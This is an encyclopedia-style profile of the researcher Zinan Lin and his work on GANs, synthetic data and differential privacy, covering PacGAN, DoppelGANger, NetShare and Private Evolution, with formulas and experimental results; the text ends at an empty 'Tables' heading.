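# Zinan Lin: research from Carnegie Mellon to Microsoft Research

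## Who is Zinan Lin, and what path led to Microsoft Research?

Zinan Lin (林梓楠) is a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft Research. Lin works mainly on generative models, which learn from examples to produce new samples resembling them, and on using these models to share data without exposing the people or businesses behind it. Lin received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2023. Since joining Microsoft, Lin has also worked on testing the trustworthiness of large language models and making text and image generators faster.

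Several researchers publish under the name Zinan Lin. dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography, lists this one as *Zinan Lin 0001* and points to four others, at InterDigital Communications, Polytechnical University Brooklyn, Shenzhen University and Hangzhou Dianzi University. At the end of March 2026, this Lin's page listed 30 conference papers, four journal articles and 45 preprints, though many of the preprints are earlier versions of the conference papers.

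### From Tsinghua to Microsoft

Zinan Lin received a bachelor of engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2017, according to *Zinan Lin*, Lin's profile page on Microsoft's website. In 2018, Lin was the first author of a journal article with Yongfeng Huang and Jilong Wang on steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, in internet phone calls. A sender can hide a message in a call by making small changes to the compressed audio that a listener won't notice. The three looked for a fast way to detect this with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of what came before. Neither co-author appears on any of Lin's later papers in dblp, and Lin did not publish on the subject again.

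By December 2017 Lin was working on generative adversarial networks (GANs), the type of generative model studied in most of Lin's doctoral work. That month Lin, Ashish Khetan, Giulia Fanti and Sewoong Oh posted PacGAN, a method to stop GANs from leaving out some kinds of sample. Fanti and Vyas Sekar were Lin's advisers at Carnegie Mellon. The title of Lin's thesis, *Data Sharing with Generative Adversarial Networks: From Theory to Practice*, fairly describes the research, which moved over those years from how GANs behave to how a company or network operator could use them.

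*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) cites Lin's thesis as a 2022 work, while Lin's profile gives 2023 for the degree. Lin most likely finished the thesis in 2022 and received the degree in 2023.

The same paper helps to date the move to Microsoft. It introduced Private Evolution, a way to make private synthetic data without training a model. The group first posted it in May 2023, and all five authors give Microsoft Research as their affiliation. Lin belongs to the Algorithms group there. The label at the top of Lin's profile reads "Senior Researcher", but the text below it reads "Principal Researcher". An older version had "Senior" in both places, so someone evidently updated only the text, and Principal Researcher is very probably the current title.

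Lin has been first author less often since becoming a staff researcher, which is common when students make that move. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work. Through 2022, Lin was first author on nine of the twelve journal and conference publications in dblp, counting the two versions of PacGAN separately. From 2023 to March 2026, Lin was first author on two of 22, plus two preprints from 2025. Most of the recent results therefore come from groups that other people led. On one 2025 paper, *Distilled Decoding 1*, Lin is last of four authors, a position that often goes to the senior author.

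### GANs, synthetic data and differential privacy

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the GAN in 2014. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator takes a sample and estimates the probability that it is real. Marcel Neunhoeffer, in a dissertation that introduces GANs to social scientists, describes the training as a contest with a rising bar: the generator improves, the discriminator adapts to the better fakes, and fooling it becomes harder. In one formula, the contest is

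$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a real sample, $z$ is random noise, $G(z)$ is the sample that the generator makes from the noise, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate (between 0 and 1), and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the sum as large as possible, which happens when real samples score near 1 and generated ones near 0. It adjusts the generator to make the sum small, and the generator affects only the second term. Suppose the generated samples come to follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Then the discriminator can do no better than answer 1/2 every time, and the sum settles at $2\log(1/2)$, about −1.39.

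That equilibrium is theoretical, and actual training often fails to reach it. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator doesn't produce some of the kinds of samples in its training data. A GAN trained on pictures of all ten digits might draw excellent 1s and 7s but never a 4.

Lin's interest in GANs was partly practical from early on. In *DoppelGANger* (2020), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, Lin observes that privacy worries keep companies and researchers from sharing data directly. A data holder can instead train a generator on the real records and release synthetic ones in their place. DoppelGANger is a GAN that does this for time series, such as a website's daily page views or the processor use of jobs in a computing cluster. An engineer testing a traffic-forecasting tool, for example, needs realistic weekly and yearly peaks but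 not the page views of any actual site.

Synthetic data can still leak. A model may memorise some of its training records and reproduce them, and Lin and colleagues cite a long run of studies in which researchers reconstructed whole training samples from a model. Hence the interest in a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker tries. The standard one is differential privacy (DP). Wu, in *Private Synthetic Data Generation*, a Carnegie Mellon lecture by a researcher who has also written with Lin, puts the idea simply: a change to one record should barely change the distribution of the algorithm's outputs. Formally, a randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

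$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs. Since either dataset may play the part of $D$, the limit applies in both directions.

For example, a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. The true count is 100 with Alice's record in the file and 99 without it. The hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked bell) of scale 1, which for a count gives $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. The published figure is above 101 with probability 18.4 per cent if Alice is in the file and 6.8 per cent if not. The ratio of these probabilities is $e$, about 2.72, which is the most that the definition allows. An insurer who knows every other record and starts at even odds on whether Alice is in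 the file can be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the published figure.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that ceiling drops to 52.5 per cent, so the insurer learns almost nothing. With $\varepsilon = 10$, it rises above 99.99 per cent. Two methods can therefore both be differentially private but have very different formal guarantees, so any result in this field should be reported with its epsilon. The other parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit. Lin and colleagues set it to one in 100,000 in their main image experiments.

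DP is particularly attractive for synthetic data because nothing anyone later does with the output can weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the original records. Once a hospital has made a DP synthetic dataset, its developers can inspect it, train ordinary models on it or give it to outsiders without further privacy loss. Each new use of the original data does add to that loss. The usual way to produce such a dataset is to train a generator with DP-SGD, which clips each example's influence on every update and adds noise, so that the generator itself is differentially private.

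The guarantee covers only single records, so a synthetic dataset could protect every customer of an internet provider and still reveal the provider's total traffic, which may be a business secret. Lin raised that concern in the APNIC post, and later worked with Shuaiqi Wang, Sekar and Fanti on a separate theory of it, called "summary statistic privacy".

### Collaborators

Fanti is the co-author whose work with Lin spans both the doctorate and the years at Microsoft. During the doctorate, Lin and Fanti worked with Sewoong Oh on GANs themselves, and with Sekar more often on computer networks. Lin's papers with Oh included PacGAN and InfoGAN-CR, which is about disentanglement, or getting each input of a generator to control one recognisable feature of the output. Lin and Oh also worked on a paper about training GANs from mislabelled examples, which Kiran Koshy Thekumparampil led and Fanti did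 not co-write. Oh is not listed as a co-author after 2020. The work with Sekar included DoppelGANger and then NetShare, a generator of synthetic packet headers on which Yucheng Yin was first author and Lin second. After the move to Microsoft, Lin and Fanti published on ways to measure how much a data release reveals and, with Sangyun Lee, on rectified flows, a newer type of generative model that turns noise into samples along nearly straight paths.

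Lin's closest collaborators on privacy at Microsoft are Sergey Yekhanin, Sivakanth Gopi and Arturs Backurs. Yekhanin co-wrote all three papers in the Private Evolution series, which cover images, text, and the use of simulators in place of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks). Gopi worked on the image and text papers. He and Lin also contributed to a study led by Da Yu that selected public training samples resembling the private data before fine-tuning a model privately. Backurs joined the series with the text paper and led a separate paper, with Lin second of five authors, on computing how similar a query is to a private dataset. In 2025, Backurs, Yekhanin and Fanti, a collaborator from Lin's time at Carnegie Mellon, worked with him on Struct-Bench, a benchmark for private structured text.

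Bo Li, Chulin Xie and Dawn Song work with Lin on the safety of large models. Their best-known joint project is DecodingTrust, a broad test of the trustworthiness of GPT models. According to Microsoft Research's *News & features*, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign carried it out with Stanford, Berkeley and other partners. Later projects cover code agents (AI systems that write and run programs) and red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm). The teams are large, with Lin fifteenth of nineteen authors on DecodingTrust and sixth of eight on RedCode, the first of the code-agent benchmarks. Xie is also the first author of the Private Evolution paper on text, and Lin is second of its twelve authors.

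Lin's most productive collaboration since joining Microsoft has been with Xuefei Ning and Yu Wang at Tsinghua, Lin's old university. By March 2026, dblp listed thirteen separate projects with all three as authors, the earliest from 2023. Most aim to make models faster and cheaper to run. The group has cut the number of steps an image generator needs and stored models at lower numerical precision to save memory. Skeleton-of-Thought has a language model draft an outline and then write its points in parallel. More recently, the group has worked with Kaiyi Huang and Xihui Liu on generating video and film.

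Tianhao Wang, Chen Gong and Kecen Li are recent coauthors of Lin's. In 2025 the four published DPImageBench, a common benchmark for methods that generate images under differential privacy, with Lin as third author. Before then, Lin had mostly proposed such methods, and the benchmark provides a way to check claims about them, including the group's own. In January 2026 the same four posted a training method for generating such images.

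### Honours

As a doctoral student, Lin held the Siemens FutureMakers Fellowship, the CMU Presidential Fellowship and the CyLab Presidential Fellowship, according to APNIC's author note. CyLab is Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute.

DoppelGANger was a finalist for the best paper award at the 2020 Internet Measurement Conference, according to Lin's APNIC post and the code page for Lin, Jain and colleagues' *Generating High-fidelity, Synthetic Time Series Datasets with DoppelGANger* (2020). The official programme from ACM SIGCOMM (2020), the computing society's group for data communication, includes the paper but marks only the winner, a study of satellite internet by Simon Kassing, Debopam Bhattacherjee and colleagues. Both statements that it was a finalist come from the paper's own authors, but anyone at the conference could easily have checked them, so there is little reason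 to doubt them.

DecodingTrust won the most prominent award, for outstanding paper in the benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All nineteen authors share the award, though only Lin, Boxin Wang and Bo Li wrote Microsoft Research's public account of the project. The Private Evolution paper on text was a "Spotlight" at ICML 2024, another leading conference, according to Microsoft Research's publication list. Only a small share of accepted papers receive that label.

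## What did the doctoral work on GANs establish?

Lin's doctoral papers showed that a small change to the discriminator can sharply reduce mode collapse in a GAN, and that GANs can make synthetic network data realistic enough for some engineering tasks. Lin made less progress on privacy. The standard private training method ruined the synthetic data, and Lin's analysis showed that GANs trained without it provide too little privacy protection to rely on. The papers date from 2017 to 2022, and newer kinds of model have since replaced GANs in most image generation.

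### PacGAN and mode collapse

An ordinary discriminator evaluates one sample at a time, which makes mode collapse hard to detect. If a generator of handwritten digits produces only convincing 7s, each one looks real, and the problem is obvious only when several appear together. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *PacGAN* by giving the discriminator several samples at once, either all real or all generated, and training it to classify the group as a whole. They call this packing. It enlarges only the discriminator's input layer and leaves the generator and loss function unchanged, so researchers can add it to almost any GAN.

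To explain why packing works, the group used total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \sup_{S}\,\{P(S) - Q(S)\}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the real data, $Q$ is the distribution of the generated data, and $S$ ranges over all sets of possible samples. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If real and generated samples arrive equally often, the best possible discriminator is right with probability $(1 + d_{\text{TV}})/2$.

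Suppose the real data is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Generator A is uniform on [0.2, 1], so it misses a fifth of the data. Generator B covers the whole interval, but unevenly, with density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both generators are at distance 0.2 from the data, measured by the largest difference in probability on any part of the interval. For A, that difference is on [0, 0.2], where the data has probability 0.2 and A has none. For B, it is on the lower half, where the data has probability 0.5 and B has 0.3. A discriminator that sees single samples can therefore be right at most 60 per cent of the time against either generator, and training against it penalizes A no more than B.

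With pairs, the two come apart. A real pair contains at least one point below 0.2 with probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and A never produces such a pair, so A's distance rises to 0.36. The best clue against B is a pair with at least one point in the lower half. Real pairs have one with probability 0.75 and B's pairs with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, which puts B at only 0.24. The gap keeps growing as the discriminator sees more samples:

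| Samples judged together | Distance of A from the data | Distance of B from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Lin and colleagues proved a general version of this. They defined mode collapse, without reference to the shape of the data, as the existence of a set of samples that is common in the real data (probability at least $\delta$) but rare in the generator's output (probability at most $\varepsilon$). These symbols are unrelated to the privacy parameters of the same names. They proved that, among generators equally far from the data when samples are judged one at a time, severe mode collapse raises the smallest distance a generator can have under packing. A companion result shows that the largest possible distance falls for generators that neither miss a region badly nor overproduce one. When samples are packed in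 pairs and the single-sample distance is 0.2, the packed distance can range from 0.20 to 0.36, so generator A incurs the highest possible penalty.

The proof assumes a perfect discriminator and unlimited data. It also uses total variation distance, whereas the original GAN loss approximates the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The proof gives good reason to expect packing to help, but experiments are needed to determine how much it helps in practice.

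The main test used stacked MNIST, a dataset whose images each combine three handwritten digits, one per colour channel. There are 1,000 possible combinations, and a separate digit classifier can count how many appear in a generator's output. The group's baseline, a standard image GAN called DCGAN, produced an average of 78.9 combinations over ten runs. With packs of two, three or four samples, the same network produced all 1,000 in every run. The group also listed published results for three rival methods, which were 150 for VEEGAN, 48.7 for Unrolled GAN and 16 for ALI. Minibatch discrimination, an older way to let the discriminator compare samples, averaged 24.5 when the group ran it.

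This was a favourable setting for packing. Lin and colleagues note that others had found all 1,000 combinations with an ordinary GAN by making its discriminator large enough. In a harder test, with a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, packs of four raised the number of combinations found from 78.5 to 667.4, compared with 327.2 for the best version of Unrolled GAN. With a discriminator half the generator's size, packing's best result was 866.6, barely ahead of minibatch discrimination at 837.1. Packing clearly helps, but its lead over other remedies depends heavily on the network.

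Extra capacity does not explain the gains. In the main test, packs of four added only 14,400 parameters to a discriminator of 4.3 million, and widely varying the discriminator's size on a simpler dataset had little effect. On that dataset, packing mainly improved the variety of samples and did not make individual ones more realistic. Later researchers built on the idea, and *ComGAN* (2023) presents both another discriminator that uses several samples and a modified training objective for PacGAN.

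### DoppelGANger

Lin encountered mode collapse again, as a practical problem, in work on computer networks. In *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced DoppelGANger, which they presented at a conference the following year. DoppelGANger generates time series together with metadata, the fixed facts about each series. For a household's internet use, the series might be daily traffic and the metadata the provider and connection type.

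The metadata and the time series have to match. For example, fibre customers tend to use more data than cable customers. The group found that a single generator for both did not learn such links well. DoppelGANger therefore uses a separate generator to produce the metadata first, then feeds the metadata into the time-series generator at every step so that the whole series can depend on it.

Large differences in scale between series caused the mode collapse. Some Wikipedia pages consistently get more than 2,000 views a day and others fewer than 10, and GANs trained on this mixture produced series that all had much the same height and shape. The group tried some of the best general remedies, but none solved the problem. Their solution was to rescale each series by its own minimum and maximum. DoppelGANger generates those two numbers as if they were extra metadata, then generates a series on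 the common scale and stretches it to fit them.

Long time series were also difficult to generate. DoppelGANger generates them with a recurrent network, which normally produces one value per pass and loses information about distant values after a few hundred passes. Lin and colleagues made the network produce several consecutive values per pass. At five days per pass, a 550-day series takes 110 passes instead of 550, which makes a yearly pattern easier to preserve. Producing more values makes each pass harder, so the number per pass is limited.

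With long series, the discriminator also tended to overlook the metadata, which was only a few values beside 550 daily figures, so the generated metadata was poor. The group added an auxiliary discriminator that receives only the metadata, and trained the generator against both. This particularly improved results at the extremes, such as the share of pages with very high traffic.

The group tested DoppelGANger on three public datasets. The first holds daily views of Wikipedia pages from July 2015 to December 2016. The second, from the US Federal Communications Commission, records lost packets and total traffic for home broadband users. The third covers jobs on a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines in May 2011 and records each job's processor and memory use and whether it finished, failed or was stopped.

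On the Wikipedia data, DoppelGANger reproduced both the weekly and the yearly cycle. Its mean squared error on autocorrelation, which measures how closely values a given time apart resemble each other, was 0.0009, compared with 0.0103 for the next best method, a GAN called RCGAN. DoppelGANger still beat every other method when it was trained on 500 series and they were trained on 50,000. The comparison slightly favors DoppelGANger, because RCGAN and TimeGAN, the leading time-series GAN of the day, had originally been tested on series of about 30 steps or fewer, and Lin's group did not retune RCGAN for 550 steps.

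The paper's headline figure, "up to 43% better fidelity", comes from a single task on the Google data. The group trained classifiers on synthetic jobs to predict how real jobs would end. One of these, a small neural network, was 43 per cent more accurate when trained on DoppelGANger's data than on the next best synthetic data, and reached 80 per cent of the accuracy it had when trained on real jobs. Gains elsewhere were often smaller. For the total traffic of cable customers, DoppelGANger's error was 0.74, compared with 0.87 for a basic GAN. IBM tested DoppelGANger on its own cloud records and found that it closely matched the distribution of peak processor use, including the rare very high values.

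The group also retrained DoppelGANger on the Wikipedia data with DP-SGD, which gives a formal privacy guarantee, at several values of epsilon. The results were bad. The stronger the guarantee, the less the synthetic series kept of the weekly and yearly cycles, and further training made them worse. Lin and colleagues concluded that existing methods for differential privacy "destroy fidelity beyond recognition". Earlier papers had argued that such training does little harm to the data, but they had mostly judged synthetic data by how well a predictor trained on it performed. A predictor trained on data that has lost its yearly cycle can still score well, so that test would not always have exposed the damage.

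### NetShare

DoppelGANger can't simulate the detailed exchanges between two computers, and it was not designed to generate packet traces. A packet trace logs each packet's header, which gives the packet's source, destination and size. Engineers use these traces to test tools that detect attacks or measure traffic. In *Practical GAN-based Synthetic IP Header Trace Generation using NetShare*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2022) adapted DoppelGANger to generate them.

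Earlier GANs for packet traces mostly treated each packet as a separate row in a table. Real packets belong to flows, such as all the packets of one video download, and separate rows lose that connection. On traffic from a commercial internet backbone, none of the packet generators compared with NetShare produced a single flow of more than one packet. NetShare's main change is to treat each flow as a time series. It joins the records from successive periods into one long trace and sorts them into flows by their two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. Those five values become the metadata and the packets become the series, which is the form of data DoppelGANger handles.

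Across six public traces, NetShare's distributions of features such as packet size and flow length were on average 46 per cent closer to the real ones than those of rival methods, though it was not best on every measure. In one test, a neural network trained on NetShare's records to classify traffic as benign or as a type of attack was 84 per cent as accurate as when it was trained on real data.

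Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage from DP-SGD by first training NetShare on public traffic, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. They used DP-SGD only for the final training on the private trace. At an epsilon of about 24, the average error on the backbone trace was 0.23, compared with 0.35 without the public data and 0.10 without any privacy guarantee. Even this result was of little practical use, because an epsilon of 24 allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 20 billion. The group calls this guarantee moderate, but the DoppelGANger paper had described an epsilon of about 1 as a reasonable choice. The errors were also erratic. With the public data, for example, the error was lower at an epsilon of 27 than at 36, although the weaker guarantee at 36 should have made training easier.

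### How private are a GAN's samples by themselves?

Because DP-SGD does so much damage, a data holder might hope to avoid it by publishing only synthetic records and keeping the trained model secret, which reveals less than publishing the model. Lin and colleagues tested DoppelGANger with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. On the Wikipedia data the attack was right 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, but with only 200 training series it was right 99.5 per cent of the time.

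Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, a revised version of a 2021 conference paper, worked out how much protection there is in theory. Suppose someone trains an ordinary GAN on $m$ records and publishes $n$ samples from it. Under certain assumptions the samples are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, with

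$$\delta = \frac{O(n/m)}{\varepsilon\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})}$$

where $O(n/m)$ means a constant times $n/m$. More training records strengthen the guarantee and more published samples weaken it.

The proof starts from the fact that one record makes up only $1/m$ of the dataset, so replacing it hardly changes the dataset. A GAN that has learned well stays close to the distribution behind its data. Two GANs trained on datasets that differ in one record must therefore produce similar samples. Each published sample gives an attacker another chance to tell the two GANs apart, which is why $n$ appears in the formula.

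The result requires discriminators that have bounded outputs, change smoothly as their parameters change, and are rich enough to capture the differences between any two generators under consideration. Some but not all GANs satisfy these conditions. The simple $n/m$ rate also relies on the strong assumption that errors from imperfect training are negligible. The full formula adds these errors to a term proportional to $1/m$, so once the dataset is large enough for the errors to dominate, more records bring almost no further protection. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large the errors are in practice.

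Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee is weak. A hospital with 10,000 patient records could pick 100 at random and publish them unaltered. This would be differentially private with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, because each patient has only a 1 per cent chance of being picked, yet 100 patients would lose their privacy completely. The bound for GAN samples shrinks at the same rate, $n/m$, so it cannot rule out a similar loss of privacy. A useful guarantee needs $\delta$ to be far smaller than $1/m$. The group also showed that no better rate is possible for a single published sample and a very small $\varepsilon$.

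The paper's result on membership inference is more hopeful. An attacker's advantage over guessing shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of training samples, even if the attacker can draw unlimited samples from the model. This fits the direction of the DoppelGANger results, but the limit falls slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as much training data. The result also depends on an assumption about how training selects a model, which the group admits is unlikely to hold exactly.

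Lin and colleagues concluded that anyone who needs a meaningful privacy guarantee still has to use a method such as DP-SGD. They also suggested that future work aim to guarantee the privacy of the published samples instead of the whole model. Lin later used another method, Private Evolution, to obtain a formal guarantee.

### What came after GANs

In 2022 Yin and colleagues described diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, as less mature than GANs for synthetic data. Diffusion models soon became the standard choice for images because they are easier to train and less prone to mode collapse. Autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, are now a serious alternative. Lin's research also moved toward these models. dblp lists Lin as third author of a 2024 paper on evaluating text-to-image diffusion models faster, and Lin's *Distilled Decoding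 2*, from October 2025, is about generating images from autoregressive models in one step.

Time-series research still mentions DoppelGANger, though mostly as an earlier method. *Synthetic Time Series Generation via Complex Networks* (2026) describes it as one of several specialised GANs, and lists unstable training and mode collapse among the weaknesses of GANs in general. TimeGAN, which DoppelGANger beat on long series, seems to be the more common baseline. Both *E4GEN* (2026) and *Cross-View Time-Frequency Diffusion for Extreme-Aware Time-Series Generation* (2026) use it, and the second paper also compares its method with several diffusion models.

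NetShare has lasted better, and since it runs on DoppelGANger, it has kept that system in use too. *NetDPSyn* (2024) calls NetShare a prominent example of a GAN for network traces, but takes a different approach to differential privacy. It goes back to treating the trace as a table and builds synthetic records from statistics on a few columns at a time. *NetSSM* (2025) generates raw packets with a state space model, a newer type of sequence model, instead of a GAN. Its traces are up to 78 times longer than those of earlier packet generators built on transformers, the networks behind most language models. Networking researchers still used NetShare as a baseline in 2026. In one comparison on backbone traffic, NetShare's packet rate rose and fell in a regular rhythm that the real traffic did not have.

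## How does Private Evolution make private synthetic data without training a model?

Private Evolution (PE) uses an existing generator without training it, and applies differential privacy when choosing among its outputs. The generator, which has never seen the private data, produces candidates. PE uses noisy counts based on the private records to decide which candidates to keep, and the generator then produces variations of those. PE does very well when the generator can already produce data similar to the private data. Otherwise, training on the private data usually works better, though a more suitable generator can close much of the gap.

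In 2023, Lin and colleagues had two practical reasons to avoid training. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, which ordinary training software often can't compute without extra engineering. Many companies also sell access to a model's outputs but keep its weights secret, so outsiders can't train the model privately. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, adds that DP-SGD takes more computation because it needs much larger batches and possibly many more steps.

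### One round of selection

PE only needs a generator that can make random samples and make samples similar to a given one. PE also needs an embedding network, which turns each image or text into a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together. Comparing pixels directly would work badly because slightly moving an object changes many pixels but hardly changes the picture.

Suppose a clinic has 100 private images and the generator has made three candidates, A, B and C. PE finds the candidate nearest to each private image and gives that candidate one vote. Say A gets 62 votes, B gets 35 and C gets 3. PE then adds Gaussian noise to each count, here with a standard deviation of 5, and the counts become 60, 40 and 7. PE drops C because its count is below the threshold of 10. It then draws three times at random from A and B, with replacement, and each draw has about a 60 per cent chance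 of picking A and a 40 per cent chance of picking B. If it draws A twice and B once, the generator makes two variations of A and one of B, and these are the candidates for the next round.

The threshold matters more with thousands of candidates, because most counts are then almost entirely noise. The image version represents each candidate by the average embedding of several of its variations, because those variations enter the next round. For labelled data, PE runs separately on each class. Anyone who later wants more samples can generate variations of the final set without further privacy loss.

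### The privacy cost

Adding or removing one record changes one count by 1 and leaves the others alone. In each round, the most an attacker can learn about Alice's record is therefore a number drawn from a bell curve centred on either 0 or 1, with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $T$ rounds the attacker has $T$ such numbers. Averaging them keeps the gap at 1 but shrinks the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so $T$ rounds reveal as much as a single round with noise $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Each round's candidates depend on earlier results, but this does no harm, because one record can never shift the counts by more than 1. The standard formula for Gaussian noise then gives the privacy parameters:

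$$\delta = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

With the clinic's noise of 5 and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, one round gives an epsilon of about 0.73, and 25 rounds give about 4.4. To stay at 0.73 over 25 rounds, the clinic would have to raise the noise to 25, which could easily obscure B's 35 votes. A hospital with 100,000 images would give B about 35,000 votes, and the same noise would barely affect that count. PE therefore works best with many private records, few rounds and a moderate number of candidates.

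The guarantee covers every intermediate set of candidates as well as the final one. This matters when the generator belongs to another company, because that company receives the candidates but no private records. Like earlier papers, Lin and colleagues did not count the privacy lost by trying different settings on the private data. Their calculation also assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. If one record replaces another, two counts can change and the shift grows from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$.

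### Results on images

The main measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through a network called Inception and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated, and lower is better.

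Lin and colleagues tested PE on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. PE reached an FID of at most 7.9 at an epsilon of 0.67, which is a strong privacy guarantee in practice. The best earlier method fine-tuned an ImageNet diffusion model with DP-SGD. To reach that FID, it needed an epsilon of 32, which in practice guarantees almost no privacy.

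FID may slightly overstate the quality of PE's images, because PE also used Inception embeddings to select them. However, the group also got good results with a different embedding network, and classifiers trained on the synthetic images did well on real ones. They were 6.1 percentage points more accurate than classifiers trained on the earlier method's images, at a lower epsilon. Five classifiers voting together reached 84.8 per cent accuracy, or 89.1 per cent with a million synthetic images. Training a classifier privately on the real data gave 94.8 per cent at an epsilon of 1, so that is still the better option for someone who only wants a classifier.

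Camelyon17 was a harder test because ImageNet has few images like those in it. The dataset contains 302,436 microscope images of lymph-node tissue, labelled by whether they show cancer. At an epsilon of 10, a classifier trained on PE's images was 80.33 per cent accurate, compared with 91.1 per cent for DP fine-tuning and 50 per cent for guessing. PE did remarkably well for a method using a model of everyday photographs, but an 11-point loss is large for a medical task. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that training remains the better choice when private data is plentiful and no public model was trained on similar data.

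### Text

The original algorithm produced poor text. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, introduced a version called Aug-PE. It prompts a language model to write samples, then to paraphrase them or fill in blanks. The original algorithm selects samples at random and often picks the same one several times, so Aug-PE keeps the candidates with the highest counts. It also makes several variations of each selected sample and keeps the sample itself as a candidate for the next selection. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of a classifier that predicts Yelp review ratings from 44.9 to 67.5 per cent when GPT-2 wrote the text and no privacy noise was added.

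The table gives accuracy on real test data after training on synthetic text, at an epsilon of 1. The last column gives the result for GPT-3.5 with no private data.

| Task | GPT-2-Large, fine-tuned with DP-SGD | GPT-2-Large with Aug-PE | GPT-3.5 with Aug-PE | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: rating | 68.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 62.3 |
| Reviews of machine-learning papers: subject area | 38.6 | 38.1 | 41.9 | 34.4 |
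| Reviews of machine-learning papers: rating | 32.1 | 32.0 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
| Medical abstracts: next word | 31.1 | 27.2 | 32.4 | 31.9 |

With the same generator, Aug-PE was slightly behind fine-tuning on most of these tasks and clearly behind on medical abstracts. Its advantage is that it can use a stronger model whose weights are secret. But much of the gain with GPT-3.5 came from the model itself rather than the private data, which added only half a point on medical abstracts and 7.5 points on subject area.

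Aug-PE's advantage in computing time is clearer. Fine-tuning GPT-2-Large and using it to generate 100,000 Yelp reviews took 1,771 GPU hours, while Aug-PE took 27 or 139 GPU hours to produce the same number, depending on the number of variations.

### Simulators

DPImageBench, a benchmark Lin helped write, showed that PE can perform badly with an unsuitable generator. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, PE with an ImageNet model produced mostly unrecognisable shapes. A classifier trained on them was 27.9 per cent accurate at an epsilon of 1, the lowest accuracy of any private method in the comparison.

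Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3*, replaced the model with an ordinary program that draws digits. Random settings produce the first candidates, and small changes to those settings produce the variations. Accuracy rose to 89.1 per cent, though the best trained method reached 94.5. On a CPU, the program ran about 80 times faster than the model did on a GPU. Choosing this program requires knowing that the private images are digits, and Lin and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those of the trained methods.

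Simulators can also help a foundation model. On a set of celebrity faces, a cartoon avatar generator alone had an FID of 101.4, and an ImageNet model alone had 23.4. Starting with the avatars and finishing with the model gave the best score, 15.0, apparently because a crude cartoon already has the eyes and the outline of the face in the right place.

The same idea lets PE generate a different kind of data from the kind it observes. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the private data recorded how the cart and pole moved, while PE generated rules for steering the cart. The rules succeeded or failed as intended 76 per cent of the time at an epsilon of 1, and 96 per cent at an epsilon of 8. A gradient-based method would struggle with this task because it generally can't pass gradients back through the simulator.

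### Tables

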